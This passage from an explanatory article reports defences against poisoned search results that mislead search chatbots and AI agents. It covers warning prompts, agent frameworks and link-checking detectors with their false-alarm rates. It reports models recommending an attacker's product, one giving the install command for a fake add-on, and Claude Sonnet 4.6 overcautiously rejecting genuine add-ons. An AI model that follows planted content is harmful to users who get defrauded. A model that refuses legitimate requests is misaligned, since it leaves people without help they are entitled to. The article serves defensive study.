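A developer who can't retrain a model can still add a warning to its standing instructions. Chen and colleagues tested this in SearchGEO on three of the models that had been easiest to mislead. Their warning, based on guidance from the software security group OWASP, told the model to examine its sources, compare them with one another and look for signs of injection.

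The researchers also ran the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents. A framework is the software around a model, including its standing instructions and tools. They used OpenClaw's default settings, with small changes to make the results comparable.

| Model | No defence | Warning | OpenClaw | Forged authority, no defence | Forged authority, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
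| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% | 27.3% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% | 25.0% | 15.9% |

The first three columns of figures cover all six kinds of planted content. With the warning, every model recommended the attacker's product less often. MiniMax's rate fell by about two thirds, but Gemini still recommended the product in almost a quarter of cases. OpenClaw helped DeepSeek and MiniMax, but on Gemini it more than doubled the success rate of forged authority, in which a fake scientific journal praises the product. Chen and colleagues did not establish which part of OpenClaw caused this. Each forged-authority rate comes from only 44 questions, but a rise from 12 successes to 26 is too large to dismiss as noise.

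A company that tests a model without its framework may therefore get a misleading result for its finished product. It would have to test the model and framework together, and repeat the test when either changes.

Other experiments with warnings were less encouraging. Dong and colleagues found that reminding a model to be careful did not reliably solve the problem. Li and colleagues gave their five models a fixed instruction to look out for manipulated sources, and the average success rate of the attacks fell only from 50.3% to 47.0%. GPT-5.5 improved most, from 45.5% to 36.4%, but it also became more reluctant to use any source, including good ones, and its use of the other pages fell from 90% to 72%.

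Chen and colleagues argue that a defence against fabricated evidence should check where claims come from and whether apparently separate sources are independent, but they did not test this. A chatbot that traced a review, a forum post and a news story back to the same invented institute could count them as one source.

They also warn that cheaper models may give users less protection without users being told. In their main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano endorsed the attacker's product more often than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini did. A free service that uses a smaller model could therefore expose its users to more fraud than a paid version that uses a larger one.

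### When caution rejects the real thing

A model could avoid every fake product by refusing to recommend anything unfamiliar. To see whether resistant models did this, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini for OpenClaw "skills", or add-ons, in ten situations where a mistake could have serious consequences. They ran each request once with genuine search results and once with three planted pages recommending an invented skill.

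| Search results | What the model did | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genuine | Gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Planted | Recommended the invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Claude was never fooled, so a test that counts only successful attacks would give it a perfect score, but it was no use to someone who wanted a real add-on. GPT-5.4-mini answered sensibly when the results were genuine, but gave the exact command for installing the fake add-on when they were not.

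Claude's caution seems to depend partly on the task's risk. When the researchers changed four of the requests so that the skill would only read information, for instance summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight, Claude stopped dismissing OpenClaw as fake or unsafe, but it still failed to give a useful answer to three of them. It made no wrongful rejections in three tests with another agent framework, Hermes Agent, or in eight with ordinary programming tools. The problem may therefore be specific to OpenClaw, and these samples are too small to estimate how often Claude turns users away from genuine products in general.

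A chatbot that rejects too many legitimate websites could also help fraudsters. If it calls a new bank's real website suspicious, a customer may keep searching until a less cautious tool recommends a fraudulent copy.

### Checking the finished answer

The last automatic check comes after the model has written its answer. Luo and colleagues built an AI agent that reads an answer, checks each link with a detector and adds warnings or safer alternatives. They tested it on 70 answers, from ten high-risk searches for each of the seven products in their audit. Asking GPT-4o to review the answers left 64 without an adequate warning. The agent left 12, a success rate of 83%.

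The detector in this first version classified addresses by features such as length, domain age and hyphens. Many harmless addresses are also long or hyphenated, and the detector raised 368 false alarms among 1,069 addresses. Luo and colleagues report this as 34.42% of harmless addresses, but the 1,069 includes malicious ones, so the true share must have been higher. The correct rate can't be recovered, because one row of their table lists more risky addresses than total addresses.

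The August 2025 version of *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, by Luo, Peng and colleagues, describes a better detector. A language model reads the page and compares its address with the official domain of any brand the page mentions. It caught 67 of 83 malicious addresses and wrongly flagged 13 of 121 harmless ones (10.7%). Using this detector, the agent dealt with 36 of 46 risky answers (78%). Using the older type, it dealt with all 46, but that detector wrongly flagged 83 of the 121 harmless addresses.

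Even 10.7% is high when malicious links are rare. Suppose a chatbot shows 10,000 links and 0.28% of them are malicious, as in Netcraft's test of login questions. That makes 28 malicious links and 9,972 harmless ones:

28 × 67/83 ≈ 23 malicious links caught

9,972 × 13/121 ≈ 1,071 harmless links flagged

Only about one warning in 48 would be right. At the first version's stated rate of 34.42%, the detector would flag about 3,430 harmless links. Netcraft's answers contained around seven links each, so with the newer detector more than half of all answers would carry at least one false warning:

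1 − (108/121)<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.55

People who see a false warning in every second answer will probably learn to ignore the warnings. False warnings might be less common in real use, because Luo and colleagues took their harmless addresses from answers to searches built around malicious sites. Links to well-known banks and app stores should be easier to recognise as harmless. An operator could also reduce false warnings by showing a warning only when the detector's confidence is very high, but it would then miss more phishing pages.

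The 2025 version also adds a comparison with traditional search engines, which the other audits of bad links lack. Luo and colleagues report that search chatbots were both more useful and safer. This is evidence against blaming AI for every fake shop that a chatbot finds, although the study tested products from around the end of 2024 and used searches that few people would type.

### What users can do

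Customers who open their bank's app or a saved address, instead of asking a search chatbot for the site, avoid both planted pages and invented addresses. This advice is based on how the fraud works rather than on a measured fall in losses, but a manipulated search result seems unlikely to affect someone who didn't use search to reach their bank.

Relying on a saved web address fails when the address is missing or out of date. One person turned to Perplexity because their bookmark wasn't working, and it sent them to a fake Wells Fargo page. A bank card or paper statement usually has a web address and phone number that no web page can alter. A password manager is a useful second check, unless the user copies the password by hand.

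Asking the chatbot whether a link or number is genuine is unreliable. Meta's chatbot, for example, confirmed a false Facebook support number. General alertness doesn't seem to help much either. In the experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues, most participants didn't notice attacks on their AI assistant despite a warning at the start. Users need less judgement to follow a fixed rule, such as never entering a password on a page reached through a chatbot.

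A search chatbot can explain how to contact a bank without the customer's name, phone number or card number, so a customer who is asked for these details can leave the questions unanswered and still get the contact information.

When someone buys from an unfamiliar shop, how they pay affects whether they can get their money back. The cruise passenger got card charges reversed, but the developer who lost cryptocurrency had no bank to ask to reverse the payment. These are only two cases, but the difference follows from how card and cryptocurrency payments work.

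TechRepublic advises developers of AI agents that can spend money to require a person's approval before the agent makes a payment, uses a password or exports data. This gives the user a chance to stop a purchase started by a hidden instruction. It won't help a user who believes a fake shop is real and approves the payment.

### What imitated brands can do

Companies can publish answers to the questions that fraudsters currently answer for them. Podqi found the most suspicious addresses in answers about regional shops and international delivery, including for brands with no regional site. A page on the official website stating where the brand does and doesn't sell would give a chatbot accurate information to find. Swiggy Instamart could likewise state prominently that it has no support line. A retailer that closes could keep its domain and leave a notice there saying that it has closed.

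Better titles and headings could make such pages easier to find, as they did in tests by Kim and colleagues. But those tests did not have official pages compete with impostors' pages, and impostors can make the same changes.

Brands can also have fake sites taken down, which should help most when a chatbot keeps returning the same phishing page. But fraudsters can put up new sites, and chatbots could still find some of the false airline numbers in archived copies of deleted posts. Podqi's rate of risky answers fell during September 2026, but its published results don't show whether takedowns contributed.
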